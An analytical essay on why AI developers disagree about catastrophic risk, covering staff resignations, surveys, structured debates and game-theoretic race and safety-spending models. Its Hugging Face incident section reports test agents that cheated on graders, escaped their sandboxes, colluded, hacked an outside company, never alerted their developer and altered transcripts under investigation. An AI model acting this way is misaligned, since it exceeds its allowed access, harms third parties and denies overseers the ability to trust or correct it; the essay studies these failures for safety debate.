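Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He resigned in September because he thought no company could build self-improving AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, though by Parekh's account he found Anthropic's efforts earnest. In a widely shared post, he wrote that employees at both companies "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

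Coxon and Amodei had both signed a statement asking governments to create a way to halt self-improving models. They agreed about the hazard and much of the remedy, but disagreed about whether a company that holds these views should keep building in the meantime.

Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Both companies said they might slow down, and Anthropic added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A news report based on insiders cannot establish how many employees hold each view, but this one suggests that people within the same company estimate the risk differently, and that the company's decisions depend partly on whose estimate prevails.

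Forlini also cites a report that staff at several AI companies, and at Britain's AI Security Institute, had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. LeCun attributes this to "paranoia". Their distress is good evidence that they are sincere, but it has no bearing on whether they are right.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can reach, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Without being told to, the models got out, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

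OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack largely to cheating. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents were separate copies of the models working on their own, and those 198 tasks made up 93% of the ones they discussed with one another. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but they believed that the marking program would also check their method. The program did not check it, so the agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face.

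OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found one another and about 700 joined the attack.

LeCun told Forlini that the incident did not worry him. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed" and called such incidents "totally preventable". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said OpenAI's management was responsible for the incident.

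OpenAI, by contrast, describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and the episode as a "warning shot". The agents' own reasoning supports this reading. Basu quotes one that noted "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" but carried on, partly because other agents were doing the same. Investigators found only a handful that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that actually did so.

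Some critics think even OpenAI has not taken the incident seriously enough. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company treats the problem as mostly prosaic and that its technical report contains almost none of the models' reasoning.

LeCun's description is correct if "asked" means that training rewarded the agents for high scores, but wrong if it means the task OpenAI wanted them to do. Stuart Russell warned about this failure, in which developers reward something other than what they want, and it counts as misalignment whether or not the sandbox leaked.

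The leak was also a cause of the attack, which needed both agents that tried to escape and sandboxes they could escape from. A fault tree would join these two causes at an AND gate. If an agent tries to escape in one run out of 100, and one attempt in 100 succeeds, an escape happens once in 10,000 runs. Sandboxes that stopped nine out of ten of these escapes would cut the rate to once in 100,000 runs, and so would training that made attempts ten times rarer. LeCun is therefore right that better containment could have prevented the attack.

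But the two causes change differently as models improve. If the next model is no more inclined to escape but succeeds in one attempt in five, the rate rises to one escape in 500 runs. LeCun's remedy works as long as sandbox builders stay ahead of the models inside. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* also stresses how hard powerful systems can be to contain. OpenAI responded to both causes, with more isolated sandboxes and stricter alignment requirements.

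### Why the inquiry did not settle the matter

After the Tay Bridge fell, engineers could measure the load at which pieces of its ironwork broke. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident depended much more on the company they were investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises by two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

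The agents had produced far more text than three people could read. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the investigators used an estimated $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models to investigate other OpenAI models, and warned that this could weaken their findings. Basu adds that the AI assistants sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong. The agents under investigation had also altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined.

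OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. An internal team noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, according to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not grasp its significance.

Better access would have filled in details but probably not ended the argument, because the two sides already agree on most of the facts. LeCun accepts that the agents broke out, and OpenAI accepts that its sandboxes failed. An event settles a dispute only if one side had thought it very unlikely. Under the accepted theory, a 42 mph wind had almost no chance of bringing down the Tacoma Narrows bridge, so the collapse refuted the theory.

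The Hugging Face attack was a weaker test. Suppose that people who fear misalignment would have given such an incident an 80% chance of happening by now, and that sceptics, who expect companies to build bad sandboxes, would have given it 50%. By Bayes' rule, the incident multiplies the odds that the fear is justified by

0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6

Someone who started at 1% should move to about 1.6%, and someone who started at 50% should move to about 62%. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of almost 40.

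The inquiry also gave other developers no way to calculate their own risk. After the Key Bridge collapsed, the owners of other bridges could apply a formula to their own, but no formula converts the events at OpenAI into a probability for Meta or Google DeepMind. Each company has to judge how closely its models and sandboxes resemble OpenAI's, and one that already distrusts the comparison can decide that they differ.

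### Surveys and structured debates

Researchers have studied the disagreement in three ways. In the largest survey, Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers in 2024 and published the results in 2026. All the respondents had presented papers at big AI conferences, and most were academics with no company affiliation. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Of all the respondents, 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

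This is strong evidence that the fear is common among people who understand the technology, but much weaker evidence for the 10% figure. A conference paper shows that someone can build or analyse AI systems, not that they can predict how those systems will affect the world, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. The headline also groups people who would say 10% with people who would say 80%, and almost half the respondents gave a figure below 10%.

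In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried to find out why such estimates differ. It brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI risk and others sceptical, for about two months of discussion. The concerned group were specialists, and their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with good records on shorter-term questions, had a median estimate of 0.12%.

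Both groups looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' answers implied that settling it would narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. Neither group moved far towards the other during the study. The Hugging Face incident concerned similar abilities, so given these results, it is unsurprising that the incident did not end the argument.

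The groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause severe harm over the next thousand years, including extinction, large falls in population or very low well-being. The sceptics thought serious harm was possible but mostly expected it to arrive more slowly, if at all, which would leave more time to prevent it. Only 22 people took part, so one or two unusual views could have changed either median.

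In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analyzed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and early 2026. They used language models to break each guest's opinions about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, excluding pairs from the same speaker. In 82% of the remaining 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions contradicted each other.

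For each contradiction, the researchers used the models to look for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. They then compared the type of each root disagreement with how often the speakers used premises of that type.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| How one thing causes another | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
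| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Guests disagreed mainly about what would happen next and why. Most of the few other disputes were over definitions. Guests seldom disagreed about present facts, though they discussed them a great deal. The pessimists' most common argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for people. Optimists replied most often that nobody has a credible near-term route to superintelligence, and some added that designed machines would lack the drives of evolved creatures.

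Speakers often leave their values unstated, so an analysis of transcripts might miss moral conflict. Koçak and colleagues had the models fill in unstated premises and found that 42.5% of the value judgments were unstated. They also note that months of direct discussion between opposing experts had led to the same conclusion, that the dispute is more about causes and forecasts than morals. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

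The thousands of pairs come from fewer than 200 conclusions, which the researchers allowed for in their margins of error. One podcast host chose all the guests, and every episode predates the Hugging Face incident. The language models used for the analysis included products of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are parties to the argument. These limitations don't make the main result implausible, but the percentages could easily be different with another set of speakers.

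### What kind of dispute each one is

Frontier developers disagree about numerical estimates, which failure model is right, whether a hazard exists, what counts as evidence, and what to do.

| Dispute | Main parties | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a catastrophe? | People who all fear one | A number |
| How soon will much more capable AI arrive? | Concerned and sceptical forecasters | A number |
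| Will containment keep up with capability? | OpenAI and LeCun | Which model is right |
| Can AI escape human control at all? | Most American developers against Huang | Whether the hazard exists |
| What does an attack by today's models reveal about later ones? | OpenAI and LeCun | What counts as evidence |
| Should companies slow down together? | Amodei and Zuckerberg | What to do |

Even people who agree that the danger is serious give very different estimates of its probability. Alexander quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, as putting it between 10% and 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. The two estimates may refer to different events or periods, but a safety margin set for Kokotajlo's figure would also satisfy Hinton.

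The disputes are connected, so settling one could settle others. Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun's appearance on the podcast with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both men treated extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expected capability to grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and Yampolskiy did not. Settling that disagreement would also settle four others between them.

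Two more disagreements would remain. LeCun argued that good AI systems could counter bad ones, as spam filters counter spam, while Yampolskiy replied that there would be no second chance after an existential failure. LeCun also argued that people have long found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy thought that history irrelevant because it consists of failures that people survived. This last dispute is the hardest to resolve with evidence, since no number of recoverable failures can prove that the next one will be recoverable.

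Koçak and colleagues warn that disputes about causes and forecasts can turn into disputes about identity, which evidence is less likely to settle. LeCun called Amodei "deluded" and "crazy" in the Forlini interview, and described effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with AI risk, as "super toxic".

### Whether beliefs follow money

LeCun says that many people who work on AI safety "have an agenda to push". Alexander describes three common versions of this accusation against companies that warn about their own products: that they are advertising how powerful the products are, distracting the public from present harms such as plagiarism, or seeking rules that would shut out smaller competitors.

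LeCun himself undermines the advertising theory by calling the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Alexander responds to the charge as a whole by arguing that independent experts are just as worried, relying partly on the survey by Grace and colleagues. He also shows that the worry came before the money. Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he had no job in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was already saying that companies would have to cooperate to avoid an arms race.

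Some people have also risked or given up money because of their beliefs. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic.

These are good reasons to think the fear is sincere. They are less helpful on the narrower question of whether people who fear the technology should be building it. Researchers who think the risk is negligible have little reason to join a company for its safety work, and some of those who think it intolerable resign, so the people who stay are likely to believe both that the danger is real and that their work is justified. Their salaries depend on the second belief, and Alexander's evidence does not address it. A company can also sincerely want regulation that benefits it.

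Alexander quotes a New Yorker account of how caution and the desire to win conflicted inside OpenAI. In 2017 its policy adviser, Page Hedley, outlined a coalition of laboratories that might prevent an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, the company's president, kept coming back to how to raise more money and win. Amodei's faction wanted more caution and, according to Alexander, usually lost.

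The charge applies to the sceptics as well. A slowdown could cost Nvidia sales. LeCun runs AMI, which Alexander values at $3 billion, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that he was raising $1 billion while warning of a bubble among his competitors. AMI's investors will do better if language models are the dead end he describes. But the test that helps Amodei also helps LeCun, because he was dismissing fears of an AI takeover long before AMI existed. He worked for Facebook at the time, though, so he was never as free of commercial interest as Amodei was in 2013.

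The power industry also had a stake in the results of the earthquake study it paid for, but anyone who suspected bias could rerun the calculation with different earthquake rates and see how much the result changed. People who distrust Amodei or LeCun have no such calculation to rerun, which may be why they spend so much time discussing motives.

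## Whether wanting safety is enough when risk estimates differ

Even if every AI builder feared a catastrophe as much as its critics do, the builders would still differ in their risk estimates. A small model with invented numbers can illustrate the effect of that difference alone, but it is not a forecast of what any company will spend.

### A model of safety spending

A builder spends an amount s on safety and wants to minimise its total expected cost:

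s + pL·e^(−ks)

- p is its risk estimate, the probability it gives to failure if it spends nothing.
- L is its own loss if the failure happens.
- k is the effectiveness of spending. With k = 1, each unit spent removes about 63% of the remaining risk.

One more unit of spending costs 1 and reduces the expected loss at a rate of kpL·e^(−ks). The builder should keep spending until that rate falls to 1, which happens when e^(−ks) equals 1/(kpL). Solving for s gives

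s* = ln(kpL) / k

If kpL is 1 or less, even the first unit costs more than it saves, and the builder spends nothing.

Suppose a worried builder puts the risk of failure at 1 in 10 and a sceptical builder puts it at 1 in 1,000. Both are equally averse to failure, since each would lose 1,000 from it, and k is 1 for both. The worried builder spends ln(100), or about 4.6, on safety, while the sceptical builder spends ln(1), or zero. By the worried builder's estimate, its own system then has a 0.1% chance of failing and its rival's has a 10% chance.

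A third builder, with an estimate between the two, brings out something less obvious.

| Risk estimate | Spending | Remaining risk, by its own estimate | Remaining risk, by the worried builder's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.1% | 10% |

All three could honestly tell a regulator that the remaining risk is 0.1%. In this model, any builder that spends on safety stops when its own estimate of the risk falls to 1/(kL), whatever its initial estimate. A company's sincere statement that its remaining risk is very low is therefore little evidence of how much protection it has bought.

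Caring more about safety can offset a lower risk estimate, because the formula depends only on the product of p and L. But the sceptical builder would have to consider failure 100 times as bad as the worried one does to spend the same amount. A builder that puts the risk at zero will spend nothing, however bad it thinks failure would be.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) does this kind of calculation for society as a whole. He calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. He finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. By the same reasoning, someone who puts the risk at 1 in 100,000 would value avoiding it at $100 per person.

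Builders can also disagree about k. A builder that accepts the worried builder's estimate of 1 in 10 but puts k at 0.01 will spend nothing on precautions, because it expects them to achieve almost nothing. An outside observer could not distinguish this builder from the sceptic.

The model uses an exponential curve for convenience, since nobody has measured how spending reduces the risk of misalignment. Any curve with diminishing returns would rank the builders in the same order. Treating safety as a single product is more misleading, because two builders with equal budgets may buy protection against different failures.

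The calculation also counts only the builder's own loss. If outsiders would lose nine times as much as the builder, the total loss is 10,000, and the right amount to spend at the worried builder's risk estimate rises from 4.6 to 6.9. The gap is probably widest for harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies these as the cases where companies have least reason to invest in prevention.

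### The unilateralist's curse

If one builder's failure would harm everyone, the worried builder's precautions do not protect it from its rival's failure. It has spent 4.6 on precautions and, by its own estimate, still faces a 10% chance of disaster from the rival's system. The risk to everyone depends heavily on the least worried builder.

The unilateralist's curse is a general version of this problem. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a risky step alone, that step tends to be taken too often. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, the philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win and so overpay.

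Suppose that a step, such as releasing a powerful AI model, has a true value of −1, so that everyone would be better off without it. Each builder estimates the value with a standard error of 1 and goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. A single builder will make that mistake only if its error exceeds +1, which happens 16% of the time. With five independent builders, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

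1 − 0.84⁵ = 0.58

With ten builders it is 82%, even though none of them is selfish and their errors average out to zero. The highest estimate determines what happens, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

In 1859 many landowners could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin did, and reportedly said that "a few rabbits could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and stripped large areas of farmland. His neighbours may have judged the risk better, but that did not prevent the damage.

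Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the effect. Builders could do this by pooling their evidence, by voting, or by letting one builder decide for all. In principle, they could choose that builder by something as arbitrary as height. If the builders cannot communicate, each can demand a higher estimate before acting. In one version of the model, the best threshold rises from 0.54 with two builders to 1 with four.

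The table applies several rules to five independent builders, first for a step worth −1 and then for one worth +1.

| Rule | Harmful step goes ahead | Beneficial step is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one builder may proceed | 58% | 0.01% |
| One builder, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| Builders average their estimates | 1% | 1% |
| Any one builder may veto | 0.01% | 58% |

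### Objections to the curse

The objection in the table's bottom row is that a veto gives the most pessimistic builder the power that the most optimistic one has under a free-for-all. It blocks good steps as often as the free-for-all permits bad ones. Bostrom and colleagues accept this as the same curse in reverse. They cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution that the other four think beneficial. The curse therefore supports deciding together but does not by itself favour caution.

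AI builders are also far from independent. They read the same papers, hire one another's staff and study the same incidents. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that at least one of five takes the harmful step falls from 58% to about 41%. If they all make exactly the same error, it falls to 16%, the same as for a single builder. In an earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas concede that people in real cases probably share information and start from different assumptions, and that accounting for this would make the model much more complicated.

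Voting and averaging work because independent errors cancel out, but shared evidence can lead everyone to make the same error. If voters' errors were identical, a majority would approve the harmful step 16% of the time, compared with 3% if their errors were independent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. All 14 are wrong together about once in 20 million questions when their errors are independent, and about once in 67 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Builders who agree about a risk may therefore have less evidence between them than their number suggests, which was part of the problem with expert opinion on tsunamis before Fukushima.

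A broader complaint is that conformity would have blocked much of what people now admire. Bostrom and colleagues raise the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them was wrong. The 2013 draft also admitted that the principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church, and called this "embarrassing for our argumentation". An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, adds Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. It argues that loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of doing anything new already hold people back, so a further rule against acting alone would mostly slow progress.

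The philosophers reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse can be real even if it has usefully offset excessive deference. A reader of the essay argues instead that the model never applied to Galileo and the Church, because they did not share an idea of the common good. For AI, the objection is stronger when a step can be reversed than when it can't. Semmelweis's colleagues could have gone back to their old habits if he had been wrong. A company that tries an unconventional training method on a small model could also go back, and a rule that made it seek its rivals' approval would do more harm than good.

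Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, makes a similar distinction. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016), he imagines a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The chemist should pass it on even if other chemists would not, because years of trials will catch a bad drug. The curse matters where no later check will catch the mistake. He names three such areas: rare extreme disasters, fields with little regulation, and new technologies. He thought future AI, though not the AI of 2016, belonged to all three.

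### A race between teams that agree about the danger

In both the spending model and the curse, the danger comes from disagreement, which leaves open whether builders who agreed about the risk would be safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which every team has the same view of the danger and knows exactly how much risk its shortcuts add.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team values a rival's success as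 much as its own, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Cutting precautions by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Taking the win from a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

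s = μ / (en)

or at full precaution, s = 1, if μ is at least en. With μ = 1, the probability of disaster works out as follows.

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams | Ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Five bitter rivals in a race accept an 80% chance of disaster, even though each knows the figure. They would all be better off if every team took full precautions, but a team that did so alone would lose to a less careful one. Without enmity the problem disappears, because a team that does not mind losing has no reason to cut corners.

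Disaster becomes more likely when teams know about one another's progress, because teams that are nearly level take more risks to get ahead. For two teams with maximum enmity, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when each knows the other's capability. Companies that want to cooperate would therefore do well to distinguish between sharing evidence of danger and sharing news of their progress.

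Armstrong and colleagues assume that every precaution slows a team down. A reader discussing the paper on LessWrong, in *ai arms race*, objected that teams have to make their systems safe in at least some respects to work in the real world. This is true of many precautions, and it also matters when builders disagree about the risk. The model also leaves out agreements between teams, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend.

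Economists have since reached a similar result with a more realistic trade-off, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, each keeps racing even though the expected value of reaching the goal is negative. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

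### When fear adds to the race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes this reasoning to its limit. Suppose that the first company to deploy a superhuman system takes a prize of 100 at a cost of 10, and that the system is safe with probability 0.5. An unsafe system costs every company 1,000, whoever built it. The company expects

- 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = −460 if it deploys first
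- −0.5 × 1,000 = −500 if its rival does.

Both outcomes are dreadful, but deploying first is better by 40. If the catastrophe meant a loss of 10,000, the figures would be −4,960 and −5,000, still 40 apart. The size of the disaster cancels out because the company faces the same risk of it whether or not it deploys first, so a greater shared fear of the disaster does not slow the race.

Differing estimates can make this worse. Suppose the company thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.6, and its rival's with only 0.5. It now expects −350 from deploying first and −500 from waiting, so the advantage of deploying first grows from 40 to 150. If the catastrophe counts as a loss of 10,000, the advantage grows to 1,050. A company that trusts itself more than its rival will therefore race harder the more it fears the disaster, and two rivals can both be in this position.

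This result only loosely resembles the unilateralist's curse, though Tan presents it as a formal version of it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg assume that a step has the same value whoever takes it, and in their model the least worried builder goes first. In Tan's result, the most worried builder may go first because it thinks the value depends on who acts.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the company does not. If the rival would also hold back, deploying yields −460 and holding back yields 0, so no rational company would deploy.

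### When restraint can hold

In game theory, a prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does. People often describe the AI race this way. A 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that the description is wrong if the risk is high enough. Let q be the probability that the winner loses control of its system, W the value of winning safely, and D the harm from a disaster. If the other side holds back, building alone is worth

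(1 − q)W − qD

and holding back is worth 0. Building is the worse choice whenever q is above W/(W + D). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%.

Above the threshold, the race becomes a stag hunt. In that game, hunters catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can leave to catch a rabbit alone. Each side will hold back if it is sure the other will, and will build if it is not. Neither has to be forced to keep an agreement, but each needs assurance that the other will keep it.

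For restraint to be stable, both builders' risk estimates must be above the threshold, but they don't have to be close to each other. With a 10% threshold, restraint is stable between builders whose estimates are 15% and 60%. If the estimates are 15% and 1%, the second builder will build regardless, and in the model the first does better by building as well. Two builders who both estimate 1% will race, even though they agree. Builders can also disagree about the threshold, because it depends on how bad each thinks a disaster would be compared with the prize.

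More detailed models support much of this. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed from moment to moment while safety research advances. They race when the hazard is low. At intermediate levels, racing and holding back are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Faster progress in safety and more patience both make holding back easier to sustain. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they cannot see clearly whether a rival has stopped, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that others will stop first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) likewise reports, in a survey of related work, that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to maintain.

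Tan acknowledges a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint is stable once the loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that it describes builders who have not started racing, whereas in his own model the race is under way and the rival accelerates by default. The dispute between the pessimistic and optimistic models is mainly about whether a builder that slows down can expect its rival to notice and do the same, not about the arithmetic. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn think it can if its commitment is credible, and that both firms may end up better off.

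The same question arises between countries. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States could create the race it fears by acting as if one were already under way. They recommend cooperation as well as precautions the United States can take alone, since a system that escapes control also endangers the country that built it.

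### An experiment with known risks

Mathematical models show what follows from their assumptions, but not how people behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play a simple race game and analysed the choices of 338 of them. They paired the players and asked each to act as a company developing a technology.

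In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

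The experimenters told the players what this risk was, so the players did not have to estimate it. The experiment is therefore close to a race between builders who agree about the danger.

The incentives resemble those in the stag hunt. The table shows a player's expected share of the prize if they play the same way in every round. It leaves out the smaller payments in each round and treats a tie as a simple split.

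| Maximum risk | Against a safe rival: safe / unsafe | Against an unsafe rival: safe / unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 / 90 | 0 / 45 |
| 60% | 50 / 40 | 0 / 20 |
| 90% | 50 / 10 | 0 / 5 |

At the two higher levels, a player does better by matching its rival's choice, whether safe or unsafe.

Players often chose unsafe development, and did so about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The best predictor was the other player's most recent choice. In one version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the other player had made one.

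The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, that players took risks because they were falling behind. Being ahead made an unsafe choice less likely when both players had just played safe, but this result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded each player's opening move.

Fernández Domingos and Han report that their data did not support their preregistered hypotheses and that they found the main patterns by exploring the results afterwards. In the type of analysis they had planned, the effect of the rival's last move narrowly missed statistical significance. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether the 10% group took more or fewer risks than the others. In the experiment, the setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

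Because of that last difference, the experiment probably understates how much risk real builders would take, since people have more reason to avoid a risk that falls on themselves. It may overstate it in other ways, because two strangers playing for small sums cannot negotiate, inspect each other's work or lose a reputation. The experiment is best read as modest evidence that stating the risk clearly does not stop people from matching a rival's recklessness.

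### Nuclear bombers in the air

Everyone involved in the American bomber patrols of the Cold War knew that the aircraft carried nuclear weapons and could crash, as several did. American officials flew them anyway because they thought deterrence was worth the risk. More accurate crash statistics would not have grounded the aircraft while officials thought so. The United States also violated Denmark's declared nuclear-free zone, so some of the people at risk had no say in the decision.

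Nuclear weapons are unusual, however, because they can be enormously valuable to a government and keeping them ready for use tends to make accidents more likely. A chatbot that drafts letters has neither property. The comparison fits best where a government or company thinks that whoever has the most capable AI will dominate the others, which is also the assumption behind the most pessimistic race models.

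Agreeing on the risk is not enough to ensure safety. The agreed estimate may be wrong. Even if it is right, builders may leave outsiders to bear the harm, cut precautions to stay ahead of one another, or accept a known danger for something they value more.

### Different estimates, same precaution

Builders who disagree about the risk of a catastrophe can still take the same precaution if it is worth having for other reasons. Companies lose customers when their products are unreliable, and courts may make them pay for damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability and the benefits of reliable systems among the reasons competition does not always reduce safety.

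The spending model can include this. Let M be the ordinary losses, such as refunds and lost sales, that the builder expects if it spends nothing, and suppose that the same spending reduces them at the same rate. The best amount to spend becomes

s* = ln(k(pL + M)) / k

If M is 99, the sceptical builder, which had spent nothing, now spends 4.6, exactly what the worried builder spent when it considered only catastrophe. The worried builder now spends 5.3 and estimates the remaining risk at 0.05% for its own system and 0.1% for its rival's. By its estimate, the rival's system was a hundred times as risky as its own and is now twice as risky, although neither builder has changed its mind about the danger.

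Many real precautions could work like this. A company that regards AI takeover as a fantasy still does not want its programming assistant to delete a customer's files, or its test models to break into another firm's computers. It has commercial reasons to build secure sandboxes, record what its agents do and stop thieves from copying its models. Tsoy's model of the market suggests that ordinary competition can do much to reduce frequent errors that annoy customers.

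The overlap is only partial. Searching for hidden aims in a model that behaves well has little commercial value to a builder who does not believe in them, and holding back a finished model for six months has a large commercial cost. For precautions like these, M is zero or negative, and the sceptical builder again spends nothing. Commercial pressure can even favour the wrong version of a precaution, since customers would also be satisfied with a model that has learned to hide its misbehaviour.

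Builders with very different risk estimates can still take the same precaution if it improves the product or if all their estimates are high enough to justify it. But when preventing catastrophe is the only reason for a precaution, a builder whose estimate is too low to justify it will not take it voluntarily, however much it wants to be safe. Either its estimate has to rise or someone else has to require the precaution.

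## Safety rules that do not require agreement about the risk

A bridge contractor who thinks the code's wind load is far too high still has to design for it. The inspector checks his bracing without asking whether he agrees with the figure. The contractor can lobby to change the code, but he has to follow it until it changes.

Governments, courts and insurers could treat AI developers the same way, and require precautions even from a company whose own risk estimate is too low to justify them. But bridge codes came from engineers who shared a failure model. The people writing rules about misalignment disagree about the danger as much as AI developers do, so they need rules that work with only part of a failure model.

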